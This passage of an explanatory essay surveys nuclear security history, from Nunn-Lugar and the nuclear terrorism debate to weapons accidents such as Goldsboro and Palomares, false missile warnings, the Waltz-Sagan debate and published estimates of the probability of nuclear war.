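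The United States paid for much of the work through a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose 1991 law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget in the first year. The early money bought secure containers, armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving warheads. Later funds were spent on cutting up bombers and submarines, blowing up missile silos, and housing officers whose units had closed. The programme also paid for fences and alarms at storage sites, and for civilian research by weapons scientists who might otherwise have looked for work abroad. In 1994 an American team packed up about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some thirty times the amount in all NTI's smuggling cases, at a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee.

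No finished weapon is confirmed to have gone missing during any of this. In 1997 the Russian general Alexander Lebed claimed that the army could not account for more than 100 suitcase-sized bombs. The Russian government denied it, and none has been found.

### How likely is nuclear terrorism?

Many people in the 1990s and 2000s worried less about new nuclear-armed states than about terrorists with stolen material. The best-known warning came from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, whose 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* judged that, if nothing changed, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was "more likely than not". Groups such as al-Qaeda wanted a bomb, thousands of weapons and tonnes of material were badly guarded, and a crude uranium device needs little scientific skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Terrorism* (2016)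 still calls the threat serious and says 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Allison also thought such an attack was preventable, because terrorists cannot make fissile material and governments can lock it up.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, replied in *Atomic Obsession* (2009) that such fears were wildly exaggerated. He listed 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome, from obtaining the material without raising an alarm to recruiting specialists who would keep quiet, building a device that worked and delivering it. If the chance of clearing each one were a half, the chance of clearing them all would be

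(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

and if it were a third, less than one in three billion. Mueller also thought the fear itself had done great harm, above all by helping to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

His arithmetic is weak because the result depends so heavily on the chance assumed for each step. At nine in ten instead of one half, the result is 12 per cent, more than 100,000 times higher. The steps are also not independent. A group with enough money and discipline to steal the uranium is probably better than average at everything that follows, and it can choose the easiest route or try again. Matthew Bunn, also at Harvard, published a model in 2006 that allowed for repeated attempts. Using illustrative figures that were also guesses, it gave a 29 per cent chance of an attack somewhere in the world over ten years.

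The decade covered by Allison's forecast ended in 2014 without an attack, and there has been none since. This record favours Mueller to some extent. One failed forecast of slightly over 50 per cent proves little, but if the risk had stayed at 50 per cent a decade, the chance of going 22 years without an attack would be only about one in five. The groups that tried to acquire nuclear weapons or material also did badly. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, looked for uranium on a ranch in Australia and for weapons in Russia, then settled for nerve gas. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s and was probably swindled. The known trafficking cases are consistent with this. A specialist whom Caspar Trimmer interviewed for SIPRI called them "small and overhyped", and most of the sellers were amateurs after money.

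Allison's defenders can fairly say that governments changed the policies he was warning about. World leaders held four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, and in that time the number of states in a convention against nuclear theft and sabotage more than tripled, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security* says 20 states now have at least a kilogram of weapon-usable material, down from 40 in 2005, although the Journal's figure is 22. We can't know how much of the absence of nuclear terrorism is due to better security and how much to the difficulty that Mueller described. Mueller's probabilities were probably closer to the truth, but Allison's remedy was still sensible, because guarding the material costs little compared with the loss of a city.

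### New nuclear states, or faster ones?

In every known case where a leak helped a state get the bomb, the state was already seeking it. Stalin had a bomb project before Fuchs reached Los Alamos, and China and Israel had started their programmes before foreign help arrived. In January 1972, Bhutto told Pakistani scientists that he wanted a bomb, almost four years before Khan returned to Pakistan. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus are the only states that acquired weapons without seeking them, and they gave them up.

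Leaks sped up the Soviet Union's nuclear program. The country had the scientists, the industry and a dictator willing to spend whatever was necessary, so it would have had a bomb by the early 1950s anyway.

Pakistan, by contrast, might have waited another decade for its first weapon without the URENCO designs. It had hoped to get plutonium with a French reprocessing plant, but France backed out in 1978 under American pressure, and Pakistan's own plutonium production reactor did not start until 1998. Israel, with a population of little more than two million in 1960, would also have struggled to build Dimona alone.

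A delay of that length can give outside pressure time to stop a weapons program, as American pressure did in Taiwan and South Korea before either had the material for a bomb. Pakistan already had its enrichment plant by the 1980s, when the United States began waiving sanctions because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The stolen centrifuge designs may therefore have determined whether Pakistan got nuclear weapons, as well as when.

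## How often have the holders' own weapons and warning systems failed?

A state can keep its nuclear weapons out of everyone else's hands and still come close to disaster with them. A bomb may burn or fall out of an aircraft, a warning system may show an attack that is not happening, or a crew may move or fire a weapon without orders. An accident with a bomb could destroy a town, and a false warning could lead a president to deliberately start a war.

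### Accidents with bombs and missiles

The fullest public record is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, which lists 32 American accidents. The list includes any unexpected event in which a weapon or one of its nuclear components exploded, burned, leaked radioactivity, went missing or endangered the public. None produced even a partial nuclear explosion, but conventional explosives went off in ten of the accidents.

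Counts of American nuclear weapons accidents vary with who is counting and what they count as an accident. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) notes that the number the Pentagon admitted to rose from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 by 1980, and that its list still leaves out four accidents with Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962. The Pentagon's definition of an accident also excludes many lesser mishaps. When a warhead fell about eight feet from a navy missile in Florida in 1966 and was only dented, the Pentagon classed it as an "incident". The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons had been in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

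All but one of the 32 accidents happened before 1969. In the 1950s the air force constantly moved bombs between bases. It then began airborne alert, keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground.

In most of the early accidents a nuclear explosion was impossible, because the crew carried the bomb's fissile material in a separate capsule or left it behind. In March 1958 a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb near Florence, South Carolina. Its explosives injured several people, but the plane carried no capsule. Around that time the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, whose fissile core sits permanently inside the explosives. These were ready for use at once, but their safety depended on switches. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), an officer assured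 President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed, and the bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was carrying two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, about 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reconstructs what happened to the bombs from the papers of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for their arming systems.

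As the bomb bay twisted, it pulled out a pin that only the crew were supposed to remove, from the cockpit. One bomb then behaved much as it would have in a real attack. Its generator supplied power as the bomb left the aircraft, pressure switches sensed the altitude, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb reached the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

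The bomb did not explode, because one switch was still set to "safe". The switch needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit to move to "armed", and none came. Sandia's engineers knew of some 30 other incidents in which the same kind of switch had moved by accident.

The second bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart in a field. Its timer never started the high-voltage battery, so it was further from a nuclear explosion than the first. But the impact turned its safety switch to "armed" and also broke the contacts that the switch needed to work. The Pentagon's list says that nothing exploded, but a 1987 Sandia review says that this bomb's conventional explosives went off. Part of its uranium is still underground, and the air force bought the right to stop anyone digging there.

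Engineers add safeguards to a bomb on the assumption that they will fail independently. If a bomb has four, and each fails in one crash out of a hundred, all four should fail together only once in a hundred million crashes. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the aircraft defeated nearly all of the safeguards at once, though the last one worked. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. He titled his memo "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb", according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

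Airborne alert continued for another seven years. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast. Seven of the eleven airmen died, and four hydrogen bombs fell. Searchers found one on the ground and, in April, another in the Mediterranean. The explosives in the other two went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the countryside. (The National Security Archive says this happened to three bombs, but the Pentagon describes what happened to each of the four.) American troops removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

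Two years later a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The crash destroyed all four of the plane's bombs and spread radioactive debris. The clean-up lasted four months and removed 237,000 cubic feet (about 6,700 cubic metres) of ice, snow and water.

At both Palomares and Thule, the bombs' arming systems and the design of their explosives worked as intended. Implosion works only if the explosives around the core detonate at several points at the same instant. In a "one-point safe" weapon, an explosion that starts at a single point blows the core apart before a significant chain reaction can develop. The accidents therefore caused plutonium contamination without a nuclear explosion. But the bombs had little protection against the explosives detonating by accident. The Pentagon ended airborne alert in 1968 because of these accidents, the cost, and the arrival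 of missiles that could survive an attack.

### Making the bombs safer

After Thule, officials set a new standard for accidental nuclear explosions. According to the National Security Archive, the risk for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more could not exceed one in a million a year, even allowing for crashes and fires. Nobody could confirm such a figure by testing, so engineers looked for designs in which an accident would disable the bomb.

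One result was a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. Switches called strong links let current through only after they receive a particular pattern of pulses, which a short circuit or lightning strike is very unlikely to produce, whereas the switch at Goldsboro needed only 28 volts. The barrier also encloses weak links, which are parts the bomb needs in order to work. In a fire, they fail before the strong links do.

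Insensitive high explosives can burn or take a hard knock without detonating, so a crash like those at Palomares and Thule is much less likely to scatter plutonium. But they release less energy for their weight, which is partly why the warheads on American Trident submarine missiles still use older explosives.

Older weapons stayed in service for years. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts could not say how likely some of them were to explode in an accident. They wanted urgent action on four types, including the B28 bomb, the model in the Palomares and Thule accidents. Senior officials preferred more studies and gradual replacement because no accidental nuclear explosion had yet happened. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979.

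The last accident on the list happened the following year at Damascus, Arkansas. A repairman dropped a wrench socket down the silo of a Titan II missile, and the socket punctured a fuel tank. The fuel exploded more than eight hours later, killing one man and injuring 21. The warhead stayed intact and did not leak.

### False warnings of attack

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watches for missile attacks on the continent. In the late 1970s, officers who received a worrying report would hold a threat assessment conference by telephone. If the attack still looked real, the next step was a missile attack conference, which brought in the president and the defence secretary.

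| Date | Cause | How far the alarm went | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978, United States | Computer error in a radar system | Threat assessment conference | NORAD found the error within seven minutes |
| 3 October 1979, United States | A radar in Oregon mistook a space object for a submarine missile | Threat assessment conference | No second radar confirmed it |
| 9 November 1979, United States | A simulated attack appeared on live screens | Threat assessment conference; fighters and the president's command plane took off | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
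| 3 June 1980, United States | Faulty computer chip | Threat assessment conference, and probably the national security adviser | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 6 June 1980, United States | The same fault | Bomber crews, who started their engines | Officers recognised the fault |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | The satellite warning centre and its superiors | The duty officer reported a false alarm |
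| 25 January 1995, Russia | A Norwegian research rocket | President Yeltsin | Its course showed that it was not heading for Russia |

The November 1979 alarm looked like an all-out Soviet attack. In a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown said officers had noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. They had dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes, and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

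Other accounts are less reassuring. Wright (2015) says in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber and missile crews did go on heightened alert. A later collection from the National Security Archive reports that, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown had an obvious reason to play the incident down, but nobody has produced evidence that the alarm reached Carter before officers cancelled it.

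A 46-cent chip caused the June 1980 alarms. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so the messages showed first two missiles and then 200.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive first dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since Odom monitored the conference call that night and a fault that turned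 zeros into twos would produce numbers like 2,200.

After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained in a letter to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond by raising their own alert, which the Americans would then see. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

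In September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite warning system mistakenly reported one American missile launch and then four more. Ground radars could not confirm an attack for several minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been about half sure. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellites.

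Petrov kept a false report from going to Soviet leaders as a real one, at a time when they seriously feared an American attack. Popular accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role, because Soviet commanders would have had other data to check and the decision to retaliate was not his.

The 1995 alarm went higher up the chain of command, although relations between Russia and the United States were much better by then. Scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told the Russian government weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some analysts suspect he exaggerated the drama, and there is no sign that he came close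 to ordering a launch.

### Weapons out of control in 2007 and 2022

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 that was taking them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. All were supposed to have dummy warheads, but six had nuclear warheads. The airmen skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale and sat there for hours before anyone noticed the nuclear warheads.

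The warheads were not armed, so a nuclear explosion was very unlikely. But for about 36 hours the air force did not know that six of its warheads were missing from storage. In 2008 it emerged that the air force had also mistakenly sent Taiwan nose-cone parts for nuclear missiles, and the defence secretary removed the service's two most senior leaders.

On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally fired an unarmed conventional BrahMos cruise missile, which came down about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. It damaged a wall but hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day, and India did not admit responsibility until 11 March.

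India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance for the accidental firing of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. In August it dismissed three officers for breaking procedure. *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?* (Negi, 2024) reports that the air force later told a court that the crew had moved the missiles by road with their combat connectors still attached to a junction box. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and rejected India's attempt to close the matter, according to Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*.

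Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because the two countries were not in a crisis and the single missile did little damage. Pakistani commanders had only a few minutes to track the missile and could not have been certain what it carried. The same mistake during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 would have been far more dangerous.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Social scientists who study dangerous technologies disagree about how safe an organisation can become. One group, based at Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents are surprisingly rare. These researchers, known as high-reliability theorists, attribute the low accident rate to backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. Armed forces seem well placed to meet these conditions, since they have money and can drill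 and discipline their staff.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and a failure spreads before anyone can step in. He called such systems complex and tightly coupled, and called their accidents "normal accidents".

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied both theories to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that Perrow's explained more. He argued that backup systems often share a hidden weakness, that tight coupling lets one failure set off others, and that people in an organisation protect their own interests and so learn too little from accidents.

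The bomber that crashed at Thule was part of a backup system. The air force kept a B-52 flying over the base's early-warning radar so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it. But if the bomber had crashed onto the station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would in an attack, so the backup could have caused a false alarm.

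The false warnings support Sagan's point that organizations often fail to learn from their mistakes. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the test for a real attack. Test software caused another false alarm in 1979. Launch on warning is the clearest example of tight coupling because it leaves little time to correct a mistake.

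In *“On the brink”—really?*, Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful, and that luck does not explain the absence of nuclear war. Chatham House researchers argue instead that the world has been lucky, and that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying the rules.

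This disagreement is partly about whether human judgement counts as a safeguard. Brown thought it did, and told Carter that the 1979 alarm had shown people correcting a computer's mistake, as they were meant to. Tertrais has the better case on the American alarms of 1978 to 1980, because satellites and radars gave officers an independent check, and most competent officers would have drawn the same conclusion from it. Sagan's account better fits Petrov's decision, because he had no such check when he made it, and another officer might well have passed the warning on as real. It also better fits Goldsboro, where the switch that prevented an explosion was of a type known to fail.

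The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is only weak evidence that the risk was low. About 16 of the Pentagon's 32 accidents involved weapons with their nuclear material inside, so a nuclear explosion was at least conceivable. If each had carried a 17 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance that none of the 16 caused one. The record therefore rules out a very high risk per accident, but it is consistent with a risk of either one in ten or one in a million. The engineering evidence is more informative, and suggests that the risk was uncomfortably high in 1961 and is much lower now.

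The record of false alarms is even harder to interpret. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, points out that the known close calls are a biased and incomplete sample because governments keep so much secret. And if an alarm had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Estimating a yearly probability of war from the near misses requires further assumptions. The record does show that false warnings recur, and that most of the known ones happened when relations were calm enough for officers to doubt them.

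### What is known about the other holders

Most of this evidence is American because the United States has declassified far more than any other nuclear-armed state. This may exaggerate how accident-prone its forces were compared with others. The best-known Soviet accidents happened at sea. The submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with three nuclear missiles, and K-219 sank in the Atlantic in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic.

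India's best-documented failure is the BrahMos launch. The Indian press also reported that the country's first nuclear missile submarine was out of service for months after someone left a hatch open. Almost no public evidence exists about accidents with nuclear weapons in China, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea, which may reflect secrecy as much as safety.

Sagan expected newer nuclear states to face an even greater risk of accidents than the United States. China, India and Pakistan have traditionally kept most of their warheads apart from their missiles, which has probably reduced that risk in much the same way as the separate capsules of the 1950s did. But analysts think that China now keeps some warheads on its missiles in peacetime, and that India may be moving toward doing the same.

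## Does the risk depend on how many states hold nuclear weapons?

False alarms and accidents are most dangerous between states that already fear attack from each other, so the chance of nuclear war is easier to estimate for pairs of nuclear-armed states than for single states. Estimating by pair also avoids counting a launch and the retaliation as two wars.

Nine states make 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2), but few of these are hostile. Nobody expects France to fight Britain, or Israel to fight India. Perhaps seven pairs have a serious quarrel: Russia with the United States, Britain and France; the United States with China and North Korea; and India with Pakistan and China. Because the United States, Britain and France are allies, a war between Russia and one of them would probably involve all three.

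If qᵢⱼ is the chance that states *i* and *j* fight a nuclear war in a given year, the yearly chance of a nuclear war anywhere is roughly

Q ≈ Σ qᵢⱼ

and the chance of at least one in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − Q)ᵀ

Suppose that four rivalries have yearly chances of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, and that the other pairs have none. These invented figures add up to 0.9 per cent a year, or about 36 per cent over fifty years.

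| Change | Total yearly chance | Chance over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 36% |
| The number of reactors in the world doubles | 0.9% | 36% |
| A tenth holder appears but has no nuclear-armed enemy | 0.9% | 36% |
| A tenth holder appears and adds one rivalry at 0.2% | 1.1% | 42% |
| The most dangerous rivalry becomes half as dangerous | 0.7% | 30% |

A tenth nuclear state would create nine new pairs of states, but the total risk depends only on how many pairs are hostile. In this example, better relations between two old enemies would offset the danger from a new rivalry.

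The sum is only a rough guide, partly because rivalries affect one another. India arms against China, Pakistan arms against India, and a war could spread from one pair to the next. The formula also assumes the same chance every year, although the real chance jumps in a crisis. This has little effect on the fifty-year figure, which depends almost entirely on the average annual chance. Uncertainty about that average matters more. If Q were equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.7 per cent, the mean of the two would still be 0.9, but the chance over fifty years would fall to 31 per cent.

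More seriously, counting pairs of nuclear-armed states leaves out nuclear attacks on states without the bomb, the only kind that has ever happened. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022. The assessment gave a 50 per cent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded his troops in Kherson.

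The table also assumes that a new holder leaves the existing rivalries as they were. Political scientists have argued about this for decades.

### Waltz and Sagan

Kenneth Waltz, one of the best-known theorists of international relations, thought new nuclear states could make the world more peaceful. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz 1981), he counted seven nuclear states in the bomb's first 35 years and expected others to join them only occasionally, which is what has happened.

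Waltz's main argument is that nuclear weapons make war too destructive to risk. A leader who starts an ordinary war may hope to win it with few losses, but one who attacks a nuclear-armed state could lose several cities. Even a small arsenal may deter an attack, because the attacker cannot be sure of destroying every weapon first. Waltz later debated the question with Scott Sagan in a book with the same title as his paper. Reason's *Learning to Love the Bomb* quotes Waltz's conclusion that "the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is more to be welcomed than feared".

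Sagan applied his work on American accidents to new nuclear states. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, written with Waltz, his main worry is that such states lack adequate controls. For deterrence to work, a new holder's enemies must not attack before its arsenal is ready, enough of its weapons must be able to survive a first strike, and none must be fired by accident or without permission. Sagan thought states in which the army dominates politics were especially likely to fail to meet these conditions. The attacks on Iran since June 2025 support his worry about the period before an arsenal is ready, although Iran denies that it was building one.

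South Asia gives both Waltz and Sagan some support. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers near Kargil crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and hundreds died on each side. Waltz could point out that the fighting stayed small. Sagan could answer that Pakistan's generals may have taken the risk because they thought their nuclear weapons protected them.

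The two men were partly counting different things. For any pair of states, the chance of nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that it turns nuclear. If neither state has the bomb, the chance of nuclear war between them is zero, so giving it to both may prevent wars but cannot make nuclear war between them less likely. A new arsenal can reduce the total risk of nuclear war only if it calms another rivalry or deters an enemy that already has the bomb from using it, as Japan could not do in 1945.

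Waltz has a stronger case if the aim is to save lives in wars of every kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two rivals would otherwise fight a conventional war every 25 years and lose 100,000 people each time, or 4,000 a year on average. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent all these wars, but that a nuclear war would kill ten million people. The weapons then save lives only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500, which is too small for anyone to measure.

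Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is a little harsh on Waltz, who could accept some risk of nuclear war if nuclear weapons prevented enough other wars. In 2010 he argued that abolishing them would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III", according to The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan complained that Waltz ignored terrorists, who would have more arsenals to steal from if more states had them. This is probably the weaker part of Sagan's case, since no terrorist group is known to have come close to a bomb. Sagan has the better argument on the narrower question of whether nuclear war becomes more likely when more states hold nuclear weapons.

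### Published estimates

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) found only a handful of studies from seven decades that tried to quantify the risk of nuclear war. Their paper, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describes 14 ways such a war could start and collects 60 historical incidents, but gives no probability of its own because experts disagree about how close those incidents came to war.

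In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, describes his paper of March 2008 as apparently the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He broke the path to war into steps and considered only crises over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports that he counted three events in about fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year. He put the chance that one of them would lead to a major crisis at 33 per cent, and the chance that a major crisis would lead to nuclear use at 10 to 50 per cent. He used the same range for the chance that nuclear use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives

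0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) ≈ 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year

Hellman compared this risk to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. He called his estimate a lower bound because it covers only one cause of war. He put the risk from all causes at roughly 1 per cent a year.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different cause, a launch by Russia or the United States in response to a false warning. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. In a fault tree, probabilities multiply when several things must all go wrong, and rates add when any one of several routes is enough.

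The study bases its rate of false alarms on American records from 1977 to 1983. In each of those years, officers held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences about possible attacks, and either none or two of the more serious threat assessment conferences. The study assumes that in a crisis, a warning from satellites or radars alone could reach the president if officers did not dismiss it in time. It estimates that the two countries are in a crisis only about one day in 600, but that those days account for roughly half the average risk.

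The median estimate from 10,000 simulations was 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The median falls to 0.3 per cent if leaders would believe a false warning only in a crisis.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, because none ever has. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusted for the false alarms that leaders had faced without launching. They knew of only one alarm that had reached a leader, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. With one case, this method gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch. That seems far too high, and they admit their method probably overestimates some of the inputs. But they also left out many ways a war could start by mistake.

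Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts, 41 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among the public. Estimates varied widely even within each group, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

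They also list earlier surveys, including one from 1997 in which the median estimate among 11 experts was a 29 per cent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. A 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar found a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and most respondents expected such an attack to come from terrorists. Forecasters quoted in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35 per cent.

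| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Russian or American launch on a false warning | 0.9% |
| Expert survey, 1997 | Use in combat | 0.7% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than ten million deaths | About 0.25% |
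| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than ten million deaths | About 0.05% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A single bomb in one city would count as an attack in the Lugar survey, but would probably not kill ten million people.

The estimates still conflict when the event is nearly the same. Williams and colleagues also asked about a nuclear attack by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack. The median expert put the chance of this before 2030 at 1.3 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent a year. The median superforecaster put it at about 0.02 per cent a year. The fault-tree estimate is roughly four times the experts' figure and fifty times the superforecasters', even though it covers only two countries.

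Breaking the path to war into steps still leaves guesswork, because the total depends heavily on the chance assumed for each step, as it does with Mueller's list of obstacles to nuclear terrorism. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment asked 36 forecasters and nuclear experts to estimate such steps for imaginary crises in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on an American state differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. The estimates varied so widely that the organisers could not tell whether crises with China, Russia or North Korea were the most dangerous. There was no consistent difference between the nuclear experts' estimates and the forecasters'.

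Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that were settled within about six months, and nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear wars, so their estimates of nuclear risk may not be more trustworthy than other people's. Scouras, in *Reflections*, compares historical case studies, expert judgement, risk models and complex systems theory, and concludes that none is enough alone.

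The long peace is also a poor test. The world has had at least two nuclear-armed states since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war between them rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a constant yearly chance above about 4 per cent. Every figure in the table is below that. Ruling out 1 per cent would take about 300 years of peace, and 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of getting through those 77 years, compared with 93 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. The peaceful record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

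A yearly chance between 0.05 and 1 per cent seems reasonable, which means a chance of about 2 to 40 per cent over fifty years.

### New holders and old rivalries

Forecasters agree more about what would change the risk than about how large it is. When Williams and colleagues asked how much the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would rise if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, the median expert estimated 50 per cent and the median superforecaster 20 per cent. For any other new nuclear state, the estimates were 30 and 20 per cent. The invented rivalry in the example above has a similar effect, adding 0.2 percentage points to a total of 0.9 per cent.

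A war involving existing holders would raise the risk more. Both groups thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year would roughly triple the chance of catastrophe, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would about double it. These figures reflect more than cause and effect. News of an Iranian bomb, for instance, would also suggest that diplomacy had failed, and a forecaster might raise the estimate for that reason.

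The survey asked participants to count only the direct effects of each policy. The median expert thought a secure crisis line between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk by 25 per cent, and reviews to find ways a launch could happen by mistake would reduce it by 20 per cent. Ending the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would reduce it by 10 per cent, though 8 per cent of the experts thought this would make war more likely. In the fault-tree study, the median risk falls by two-thirds if Russia and the United States both keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm.

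The median expert thought the six general policies in the survey would together halve the risk. Nuclear-armed states would have to carry out most of these policies, and the median expert gave none of them more than a 20 per cent chance of adoption.

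## What can states without nuclear weapons do about a risk they do not control?

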